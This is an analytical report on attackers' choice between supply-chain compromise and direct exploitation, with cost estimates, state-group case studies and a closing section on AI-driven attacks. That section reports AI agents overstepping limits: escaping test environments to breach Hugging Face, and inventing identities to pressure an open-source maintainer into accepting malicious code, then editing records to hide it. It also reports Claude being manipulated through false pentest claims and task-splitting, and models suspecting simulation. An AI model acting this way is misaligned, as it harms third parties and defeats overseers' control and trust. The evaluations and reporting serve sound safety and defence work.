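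Criminals also trade zero-days on underground forums, but the evidence about this trade is weaker. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied listings from January to October 2026, as Antipov reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026). Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the listings, WordPress for 15% and Fortinet for 7%. Some deals closed in under six hours, but nobody independently confirmed that the exploits worked. In May, a seller asked $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a program for running websites, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026).

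### Why known flaws are so cheap

An attacker can get an exploit for a known flaw for free, because researchers often publish working code. APT41 copied such code for its 2020 campaign. Attackers can also buy exploits cheaply. TrendAI studied underground markets from January 2023 to January 2026 and found lasting demand for low-cost exploits of old flaws.

In one low-priced listing from May 2026, the seller asked $11,000 for what the listing calls a "1-day" (a newly disclosed flaw) and said it affected more than 1,000 systems, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026). If that is true, the price was less than $11 per exposed system. The listing does not name the product, and some of those systems might be worthless or impossible to break into.

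Attackers who wait for a flaw to become public also lose the easiest victims. The average time to exploit is minus seven days in Mandiant's latest figures, cited in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), so attackers typically start using a flaw a week before the fix comes out. A group that arrives later is limited to organisations that are slow to patch, though Verizon's figures suggest that many are.

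An attacker who uses a known flaw loses little if the attack is discovered, since the exploit was never secret. A zero-day, however, loses value once defenders know about it.

### From a stolen token to XZ Utils

The easiest supply-chain compromises need only a stolen publishing token, like those that package worms collect. An attacker who has one can publish a malicious version of a package within minutes, with little investment.

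XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems, is at the other extreme. Lasse Collin maintained it alone and without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by the programmer Russ Cox, dates the first contribution from somebody using the name Jia Tan to 29 October 2021. After Jia Tan submitted a change in 2022, a stranger called Jigar Kumar appeared on the project's mailing list almost immediately and began criticising Collin (Schneier on Security, *XZ Utils Backdoor*). Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

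The backdoor went into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in early 2024. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers through SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processing power and looked into it. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, within weeks of its release. According to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*, Freund said finding it "really required a lot of coincidences".

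The 29 months of work produced no known victims, but it could have produced an enormous number if Freund had not looked into the slow logins.

The labour is harder to estimate than the time because nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on it or how much of their time it took. If a skilled person costs $200,000 a year, five people working full time for 29 months would cost about $2.4 million. One person working a day a week over the same period would cost about $97,000 and could have spent the other days infiltrating other projects.

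### Did SolarWinds take 1,000 engineers?

The SolarWinds attackers were in the company's systems for at least fourteen months before the company released the first tampered update. In February 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee that the attacks had probably taken "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers", as Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) reports. Microsoft reached this estimate by listing the engineering steps it could see and asking its own engineers how many people the work would have needed.

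Errata Security (2021), the blog of the security researcher Robert Graham, puts the number below 100. Graham argues that reproducing someone else's work takes about ten times as much effort as doing it originally. The attackers could use any method that worked, whereas Microsoft's engineers were estimating how to reproduce one particular result. This is a good objection, but the factor of ten is a rule of thumb from software companies and isn't specific to the Russian team.

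The amount of code also makes the estimate of 1,000 engineers look high. OODA Loop's *1000+ Hackers Worked on SolarWinds Campaign, Microsoft Says* quotes Smith as saying that the attackers rewrote 4,000 lines of Orion's update code, or four lines per engineer. A few programmers could write that much in months. But Smith's estimate covers the whole campaign, and most of the labour presumably went into studying SolarWinds and working inside the victims' networks. Still, Microsoft had an interest in portraying the attackers as formidable, because they had abused its login systems.

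At $200,000 each, the higher estimate of 1,000 engineers working for a year would put the cost at $200 million, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 100 organisations they entered. The lower estimate of 100 engineers would put it at about $200,000 per organisation.

### Working out the cost per victim

One formula can put all these costs on the same scale:

**Cost per usable victim = (preparation + operation + expected loss from discovery) ÷ (chance of success × yield)**

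Preparation covers everything the attacker must do before they can start entering victims' networks, and operation is the work inside those networks. The expected loss is the probability of discovery multiplied by what the attacker would have to replace. Yield is counted in organisations, not money, and assumes that the attempt succeeds.

In the example below, the zero-day's price of $100,000 is Crowdfense's offer for a firewall exploit. The long infiltration's yield of 100 is slightly more than the number of customers the SolarWinds attackers entered through Orion. All the other inputs are assumptions.

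| Input | Bought zero-day | Known flaw | Long infiltration | Token theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $100,000 | $10,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Operation | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss from discovery | $50,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Yield | 50 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| **Cost per usable victim** | **$6,250** | **$5,000** | **$100,000** | **$8,000** |

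The estimate for the long infiltration is based on five people paid $200,000 a year, who spend two years preparing and one year operating. The expected loss is half the preparation cost for both the long infiltration and the zero-day. The zero-day costs $250,000 in total, and an 80% chance of entering 50 organisations gives an average of 40 victims, or $6,250 per victim.

Exploiting the known flaw is the cheapest route per victim, but only by a small margin. The zero-day would be cheaper if patching reduced the known flaw's yield from 30 organisations to fewer than 24, and token theft would be cheaper than either if it yielded more than 32 usable victims. The three costs are too close to rank with any confidence because nobody has good data on the yields.

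Other changes make a much bigger difference:

| Change to the example | New cost per usable victim |
|---|---|
| The zero-day is a $7 million iPhone exploit | $265,000 |
| Token theft yields 100 organisations | $1,600 |
| The long infiltration has an 80% chance of success | $50,000 |
| One person prepares the infiltration a day a week, and the work inside each victim costs as little as with the zero-day | $8,000 |

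The ranking therefore depends mostly on the type of target the exploit has to work on, the number of people preparing the infiltration, and the yield. Doubling the infiltration's chance of success still leaves it eight times as expensive as the zero-day, but cutting its staff can make it about as cheap as token theft. Outsiders also know less about the size of the team than about any other input.

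The formula includes the full cost of operation even when an infiltration fails early. If the attackers paid for operation and discovery only after getting in, the infiltration would cost $70,000 per victim instead of $100,000. The formula also counts waiting time only as wages, but a spy who needs access next week cannot use a method that takes two years, however cheap it is.

Exploiting more targets also raises the risk of discovery. Krebs on Security reported that Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training company, thought the SolarWinds attackers had probably weighed each target's value against the risk of exposing the whole operation. An attacker therefore can't justify the effort of a long infiltration simply by exploiting ten times as many targets.

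Finally, a victim that costs little to compromise may be of no use to the attacker. The thieves who reached Bybit through its wallet provider had one victim and took $1.4 billion, so they would have made a large profit even if they had spent $10 million on the attack.

### Has AI made flaws cheaper to find and use?

By October 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for software flaws, had verified at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports from Google's data that monthly disclosures of flaws doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws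 found by AI let an attacker run code remotely.

These figures show more discoveries but not what each one cost. Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, measured the cost by testing seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that no tested model could find the flaw in May 2026. A model found it for $43 in July, and by September the cost had fallen about tenfold, to $4.24, for a search that took 13 minutes. Xint knew in advance that the flaw was there, whereas an attacker would also have to pay for searches that find nothing.

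AI has also made exploits quicker to write. Researchers at XBOW, another AI security company, used a public OpenAI model to combine three Chrome flaws into an exploit that ran code on Windows. This took six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The article's headline gives the exploit's value as $250,000. XBOW's staff are specialists, so a beginner might need longer.

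Criminals have started to use AI in the same way. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI's help. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular tool for managing computer systems, and the criminals planned to use it widely. Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have stopped them, and SiliconANGLE (2026) also mentions errors that probably interfered with the exploit's use. The chance of success matters here too, because an exploit that doesn't work is of no use to the attacker, however little it cost.

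In the worked example, an attacker who could get and replace the firewall exploit for free would pay $2,500 per victim instead of $6,250. The remaining $2,500 is the cost of working inside the victims' networks, which cheaper flaw-finding does not reduce. Known flaws may also become more useful to attackers, because each disclosure gives them another one to use against organisations that patch slowly.

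AI can also make a zero-day less valuable by making others more likely to find the same flaw. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses "half-day" for a zero-day that may not stay secret for long because AI models search the software so intensively. A 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, found that zero-days typically lasted 6.9 years, but Ellis (2026) writes in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that this is almost certainly too long for 2026. A $100,000 exploit that lasts 6.9 years costs about $14,500 a year. If each exploit lasts only six months, constant access costs $200,000 a year, unless the price falls.

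Published broker prices have not yet fallen. But public lists change slowly. The one TrendAI collected in early 2026 comes from a 2024 buying programme, and ForkLog still gives Crowdfense's maximum offers as $7 million for iPhones and $5 million for Android. SecurityWeek reported that when Operation Zero advertised its $20 million offer, its chief executive said rivals were probably paying more than their lists showed. Real prices could have moved in either direction since AI became good at finding flaws. The best recent record of actual sales, the Williams contracts, ends in June 2025.

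## When a group can use both routes, what decides?

We can learn little about which route attackers prefer by comparing different groups, because each group has its own costs, skills and orders. Comparing attacks by the same group avoids much of this problem. Two Russian groups have clearly used both routes. APT29, which carried out the SolarWinds attack, belongs to the foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Sandworm, which carried out the NotPetya attack, is a unit of military intelligence, the GRU.

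### APT29

APT29 used both routes at about the same time in 2020. CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Exploiting JetBrains TeamCity CVE Globally* recounts that in July the American, British and Canadian governments revealed that the group was exploiting known flaws to break into organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. SolarWinds had released the last tampered version of Orion soon before that announcement. Vaccine developers were few and easy to identify, so the group may have found it practical to attack them one by one.

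CISA and five other American, British and Polish agencies issued that advisory in December 2023 because APT29 had found a new way into software companies. Developers use JetBrains's TeamCity to build, test and release their programs. JetBrains fixed a critical flaw in TeamCity in mid-September 2023, and later that month APT29 began exploiting it on servers whose owners had not installed the fix. An intruder on such a server can steal source code and signing certificates or, as APT29 did at SolarWinds, alter the software being built.

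The agencies concluded that APT29 had "not yet" used this access to reach the developers' customers and was probably still preparing. They inferred this partly because the victims were few and seemed to be targets of opportunity. The version published by CERT Polska (2023), one of the six agencies, makes the weaker claim that the agencies were "currently unaware of any attempts" to use the access as it was used in the SolarWinds compromise.

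The advisory came out less than three months after the break-ins started, which is too early to show whether the group had chosen not to repeat its SolarWinds attack. In that attack, the group needed at least fourteen months to get from break-in to tampered release, so a search for affected customers after three months would also have found none. The advisory also told victims how to find the intruders, so it may have ended an operation that would otherwise have gone further.

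The intruders copied files from programming tools and patch-management software, perhaps to tamper with updates. But they also hid backdoors inside copies of legitimate programs, and may have wanted the files for that.

APT29's next known target was Microsoft, one of the world's largest software suppliers. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) dates the discovery of the attack to 12 January 2024. The group had got in by password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. By March it had used information from stolen emails to reach some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems, according to *Update on Microsoft actions following attack by nation state actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024). Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

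Some of the emails, however, contained passwords or keys that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the group was trying to use them. If the group used one to enter a customer's network, the case would count as a supply-chain attack under ENISA's test, even though it began with a guessed password and stolen emails.

### Sandworm

Before NotPetya, Sandworm had attacked Ukrainian organisations directly. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), an indictment of six GRU officers, describes how the group sent phishing emails to staff at three electricity distributors in 2015. Preparations began in late spring, and in December the attackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers. In 2016 they entered Ukraine's State Treasury Service through phishing, then used its dedicated network connection to reach the Ministry of Finance.

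The following year Sandworm spread NotPetya through the tax program M.E.Doc. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) found that the attackers had put a backdoor into updates released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor sent them each organisation's official registration number, so they could tell whose network they were in. On 27 June they logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen credentials and redirected its traffic to their own server. NotPetya infected new organisations for about three hours and twenty minutes, and then the attackers restored the original settings.

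Sandworm could have used the backdoor to choose its victims as carefully as APT29 did among SolarWinds customers, but its NotPetya malware hit more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine and many elsewhere. Three of the victims, including a Pennsylvania hospital system, together lost nearly $1 billion.

The attack also ended Sandworm's access to M.E.Doc, which 80% of Ukrainian businesses used. Cisco Talos concluded, with moderate confidence, that the group would not have given up this access unless it already had similar access to its most important targets or could easily get it. That is plausible, but it assumes that Sandworm valued future access more than immediate damage. Roncone, Black and colleagues write in *APT44* (2024) that the group timed the attack to coincide with Ukraine's Constitution Day. A group with orders to cause disruption on a particular date might have sacrificed the access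 even without a replacement.

Sandworm has used both routes since then. In one case that Roncone and colleagues describe, it broke into a software developer and used that access to reach critical infrastructure networks in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. It then used a wiper, a program that destroys data, against a single victim. But the group often gets in through routers and VPN appliances.

Microsoft's *The BadPilot campaign* (2025) documents direct attacks by one Sandworm subgroup. Since late 2021, the subgroup has used published exploits against at least eight flaws in internet-facing software. It broke into many organisations of little or no apparent use to Russia, and did significant further work only on victims that proved valuable. The access probably helped Sandworm carry out at least three destructive attacks in Ukraine. According to ITPro's *Seashell Blizzard hacker group escalating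 attacks on critical infrastructure, Microsoft warns*, the subgroup exploited TeamCity, so Sandworm may have had the same opening to software developers as APT29.

The group's recent methods have become simpler still. Field Effect's *APT44 shifts tactics exploits edge devices critical infra* reports that in 2025 the group shifted from exploiting flaws towards targeting edge devices whose owners had left the management page open to the internet. The war may explain some of this, because a supplier compromise that takes a year does not suit the pace of Sandworm's attacks. Roncone and colleagues found that Sandworm relies on disposable tools to keep up that pace, and pauses between waves probably give it time to regain access.

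### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two Chinese groups have sought lasting access to infrastructure, mostly without going through suppliers. In February 2024, American and allied agencies reported that Volt Typhoon had stayed inside some American critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. It commonly got in through flaws in firewalls, VPN gateways and routers. In August 2025, another joint advisory reported that Salt Typhoon, which spies on telecoms companies, had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen it use a zero-day.

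These groups are weaker evidence of how attackers choose between the two routes than the Russian ones, because neither is publicly known to have tampered with a supplier's product, and perhaps neither could. Salt Typhoon also moved from one organisation to another through trusted connections between their networks, which can come close to a supply-chain compromise when the first organisation is a telecoms provider.

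Still, spies can stay hidden for a long time without compromising a supplier. Mandiant found that some intruders in 2025 stayed longer by establishing themselves on edge devices. The median time before discovery across its cases rose from 11 days to 14, partly because of long-running espionage.

### Zero-days by type of attacker

Google's yearly zero-day counts, which sort some of the flaws by who used them, partly supply the comparison that the supply-chain catalogues lack.

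| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Attributed to a type of attacker | no figure | 34 | 42 |
| State espionage groups | no figure | 10 | 15 |
| of which linked to China | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| of which linked to North Korea | no figure | 5 | 0 |
| Spyware vendors and their customers | at least 23 | 8 | 18 |
| Criminals | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The totals and most of the figures for China, North Korea and criminals come from Charrier and colleagues. The remaining 2023 figures come from Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024), which counted 97 zero-days that year, a total Google later revised. The other 2024 figures come from Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google*, and the 2025 split comes from The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited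 in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

States use more zero-days than their own row shows, because most of the spyware vendors that Google tracks sell mainly to governments. Adding the vendors to the state groups gives 33 of the 42 attributed zero-days in 2025, or 79%. Vanderlee and Carrera found only a few attacks on software makers' code or updates in 2025 and early 2026. State attackers therefore appear to use zero-days more often than they tamper with software makers' products, even before counting known flaws, which Sandworm and Salt Typhoon rely on heavily.

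A count of flaws differs from a count of attacks, though, because an attacker may need three or more zero-days to break into one phone. Google also could not attribute 48 of the 90 flaws in 2025.

These counts can easily mislead. North Korean groups, for example, went from five attributed zero-days in 2024 to none in 2025, the year they robbed Bybit through its wallet provider. That is weak evidence that they switched to attacking through suppliers, because five is a small number, some of the unattributed zero-days could be theirs, and different North Korean teams may have been responsible for the exploits and the theft.

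China's lead among states may reflect its supply of exploits as much as a preference for using them. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Cybersecurity Dive that China has a large system for developing zero-days that draws on industry, universities and government. A group that gets exploits from such a system has less need to compromise a supplier than one that must find or buy its own.

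Attackers can also break into a supplier to prepare for direct exploitation. In the 2025 BRICKSTORM intrusions, Chinese spies targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues think the spies could use stolen code to find new flaws in those companies' products. An intruder inside a software company may therefore be planning to attack the company's customers directly rather than through a tampered update.

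### Testing four explanations

ENISA's explanation, that stronger defences push attackers towards suppliers, fits these groups poorly. After SolarWinds, APT29 got into Microsoft by guessing a password, and Sandworm kept finding organisations it could enter with published exploits. Stronger defences do seem to move attackers, but often to another direct target. Browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues take as a sign that browser security is working, although they also think attackers have become better at hiding. The share in business software and appliances reached a record 48%. ENISA could still be right about particular targets, such as a well-patched agency that APT29 could enter only through Orion. Testing that would require comparing the defences of organisations breached by each route, and nobody has published such a comparison.

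**A shared local supplier makes the supply-chain route natural.** Sandworm's record gives this some support. Compromising M.E.Doc gave the group access to much of the Ukrainian economy through one company. Microsoft believes the group very likely carried out another, smaller supply-chain attack aimed narrowly at Ukraine. Sandworm has also compromised regional IT service providers, but its worldwide campaign used direct exploitation. ENISA's cases in Mongolia and Vietnam fit the same pattern. But Sandworm also attacked Ukraine directly before and after NotPetya, so a shared supplier makes the supply-chain route available but not always the obvious choice.

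**The need to hit many victims at once explains some supply-chain attacks, but not all.** It explains NotPetya well. Phishing was enough to get into three electricity distributors, but it would have been a slow way to disable thousands of companies on the eve of a holiday. It does not explain SolarWinds, where APT29 entered few of the customers it had infected. Attackers can also reach many victims by direct exploitation, as a Sandworm subgroup and the extortion group Cl0p have done, though the subgroup built up its access over years.

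The TeamCity victims and the many useless networks that Sandworm's subgroup entered both suggest that attackers take whatever access turns up. But almost any choice can look opportunistic afterwards. Opportunism also can't account for the months that APT29 spent studying SolarWinds before it tested whether it could alter Orion, even if the original break-in was lucky.

A two-step decision probably fits the evidence best. Attackers first get into suppliers and other organisations wherever they can do so easily, then decide whether a supplier's customers are worth pursuing. If this is right, opportunity is the main influence on the first step, and the second depends on who the customers are and how many of them the attackers want to hit at once. This account rests on a few operations by two Russian groups, and APT41, which also used both routes, may have decided differently.

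### How much is known about motive

Analysts infer almost all of these motives from attackers' behaviour. In March 2022, for example, intruders put a backdoor in the network of a large Ukrainian software developer whose products state organisations use. Cisco Talos suspected that the intruders wanted to attack the developer's customers, but had no evidence that they had succeeded. They might equally have wanted the company's source code or its email.

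The GRU indictment gives more direct evidence of aims. It accuses the officers of trying to undermine, retaliate against or destabilise Ukraine, Georgia, the French elections and the 2018 Winter Olympics, among other targets. It alleges that two of them wrote parts of both NotPetya and the malware that disrupted the Olympics less than eight months later, and that a third worked on NotPetya and prepared a phishing campaign against the Games. People who had helped build a supply-chain attack were therefore soon working on operations that used phishing, though the officers who wrote the malware did not necessarily choose how to deliver it.

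No court has tested the indictment's allegations. According to Lawfare, the indictment describes how the attackers rerouted computers looking for M.E.Doc updates to a server in France. That explains how the route worked, but doesn't show whether anyone at the GRU considered another route.

Roncone and colleagues report that Sandworm's parent unit commissioned a system to support cyber operations, and that leaked documents from the Russian contractor NTC Vulkan set out its requirements. The Guardian reported in 2023 that one Vulkan project, Scan-V, was designed to search the internet for vulnerable systems and store the results for later attacks. An order for such a tool suggests that the GRU expected to keep exploiting flaws directly on a large scale. But a scanner can just as easily find vulnerable servers at software suppliers, so the tool could also have supported supply-chain compromise.

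## Which routes have AI-driven attacks taken so far?

As far as anyone knows, people chose the route in all the operations described so far. Since 2025, attackers have had AI models do much of the work in some intrusions, and a few models have attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. These cases differ in who set the goal, how much the AI did alone and how it got in.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

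In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its AI model, Claude, to break into organisations' networks. The group had about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

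Human operators chose the targets and entered them into a framework they had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. The framework also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then scanned the systems of several organisations at once, listing the services running on them and looking for flaws.

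In one example, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, then wrote an exploit and checked that it worked. Claude's work took one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude then used the exploit to get in. The operators also had to approve the use of stolen credentials and decide what data to take.

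The group exploited its targets directly, relying mostly on free security-testing tools. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure measures effort, not control over the route. The operators had largely decided the route when they designed the framework to take a target and search that target's own systems. It would probably have examined a supplier only if somebody had entered one as a target.

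Some of the targets were technology companies, and the group apparently passed its access to other teams, so supply-chain attacks could have followed. Anthropic does not report any, but it could see only what the group did with Claude.

A later case is much less well documented. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions that suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The report does not describe how they got in.

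### Familiar weaknesses, attacked faster

On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The attackers use what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers originally intended these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation tests its defences by having them attacked. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise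 the European Commission.

The NCSC, quoted in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), said the frameworks used in these attacks automatically looked for weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing services and tried to exploit them "in quick succession". Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold that a person or an AI agent could then use to go further.

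None of the weaknesses were new, and according to the NCSC the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise have lacked. Most of these attacks therefore look like direct exploitation of known flaws, although "weaknesses" could also include poor passwords or configuration mistakes.

The frameworks' origin in red teaming may help explain the route. A company can authorize a red team to attack its own network, but not its suppliers' networks. Software written for this work will therefore look for flaws in the target, and criminals who reuse it adopt the same approach by default.

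The NCSC's warning is also better evidence about fast attacks than slow ones, because an agent that tries many exploits in a few minutes is easy to notice. If someone had used AI to start infiltrating a software company in September, its customers might well have seen nothing by November.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to Booz Allen, the AI found previously unknown flaws and escaped its test environment.

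The Hugging Face intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system. The AI then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI had given the models a test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They got in by direct exploitation, even though Hugging Face is itself a supplier. An intruder with enough access there might also have been able to start a supply-chain compromise by altering files that other developers download.

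Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most cases, as Martin reported in September, they used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials, which is neither supply-chain compromise nor direct exploitation.

In one of these intrusions, a model mistook a real website for the fictional target of a test. OpenAI (2026) describes the test, which was run by Irregular, a security company, and required models to find hidden information in a simulated environment. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with the real website, and a model exploited a basic flaw in the real site. It then found credentials for the site and used them.

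### An attempted attack through an open-source project

The clearest example of an AI trying the supplier route without being told to comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

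AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used these identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. The false identities resemble those in the XZ Utils attack, but the agent had been at work for days rather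 than years.

The agent was presumably trying to get a computer in the simulated network to download the altered software. GPT-5.6 Sol explored a similar route, using an access token that another company's agent had left in public to check whether a system in the simulated network was fetching updates from GitHub or elsewhere. In the same run, it also explored direct exploitation by setting up a public server with exploits for a known flaw in software on the network, but neither route worked.

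AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor estimate of how often either model would do this again, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

The circumstances make it hard to infer a preference for attacking suppliers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But that mistake cannot fully explain the rule-breaking, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

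### Testing the supplier route in simulation

AISI later tested this behaviour more systematically with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises the results, which OpenAI published with the model. The researchers gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as though internet access happened to be available. Other AI models simulated all output from Astra's tools, so Astra could not reach any real project.

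Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet. It wrote malicious contributions and created fake identities. In some cases it first submitted useful code to win the developers' trust. When the instructions prohibited internet access, it attacked the projects in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

The researchers picked situations where the assigned approach was already failing, which makes any alternative more attractive. The 12% is therefore not the share of attacks in which Astra would choose a supplier. They also did not measure how often Astra would attack a supplier if the target had an easy flaw.

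Astra often recognised that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have behaved differently as a result. This seriously weakens the test, but the results still have some value because, as AISI points out, other models have wrongly concluded that a real environment was simulated and then taken unauthorised actions in it.

### Breaking into a network with no suppliers

AISI's hardest network test, by contrast, involved only the target's own systems. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, whose security design had passed a review. AISI had not deliberately planted a way to break in.

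EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The change was rapid, since a model had first beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network only in April.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) puts the median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. The earlier worked example assumed that an attacker's work inside each victim's network costs $2,500, so AI could make that part of an intrusion much cheaper. But the conditions favoured the models, because AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them more initial access than intended.

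These 23 successes show that the models can find their own way through a well-secured network. They are not evidence of which route the models would take if they had a choice, because the simulation contained no supplier to compromise, such as a software company with a build server to break into or a maintainer to deceive. It also had no defenders, which removed much of the reason for stealth. Stealth may be one of the main attractions of the supplier route for human spies.

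Other tests of attacking ability have a similar limitation. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a browser, the browser's source code and research tools, and asked it to find and exploit flaws. After 29 hours it could run code outside the browser's protective sandbox, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. In one part, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

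Doing well in these tests shows that a model is good at direct exploitation, but nobody has tested whether it could get into a supplier and hide code in an update.

### Who chose the route?

| Case | Who set the goal | What determined the route | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored operators | the operators' choice of targets and framework | flaws in the targets' own systems |
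| Attacks reported by the NCSC, late 2026 | human attackers | largely the frameworks they used | known weaknesses in internet-facing services |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, which had set a different task | the models | flaws in Hugging Face's data processing |
| Irregular's test, 2026 | Irregular | a model that mistook a real website for its target | a basic flaw |
| Open-source project, July 2026 | AISI, which had set a different task | the agent | attempted supply-chain compromise |
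| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, 2026 | AISI, which had set a different task | the model, after other attempts had failed | simulated supply-chain compromise |
| Zero Energy, 2026 | AISI | the design of the test | weaknesses in the simulated network |

Most of the known attacks that people ordered and AI largely carried out used direct exploitation. The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026, which criminals apparently developed with AI, also fits this pattern. The package worms spread through the supply chain, but AI played only a small part in them.

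Human instruction best explains this dominance. Someone who gives an AI agent a scanner and tells it to break into a particular organisation has already largely chosen the route. In Zero Energy, the test design determined the route. Neither kind of case reveals much about what an AI would do if it could choose freely.

In the few cases where AI had more freedom, it took different routes. The models at Hugging Face exploited flaws, the Mythos 5 agent targeted an open-source project, and many others used credentials they had found. The direct attacks succeeded and the real supply-chain attempt failed, but a single attempt over a few days is too little evidence to conclude that AI is bad at compromising suppliers.

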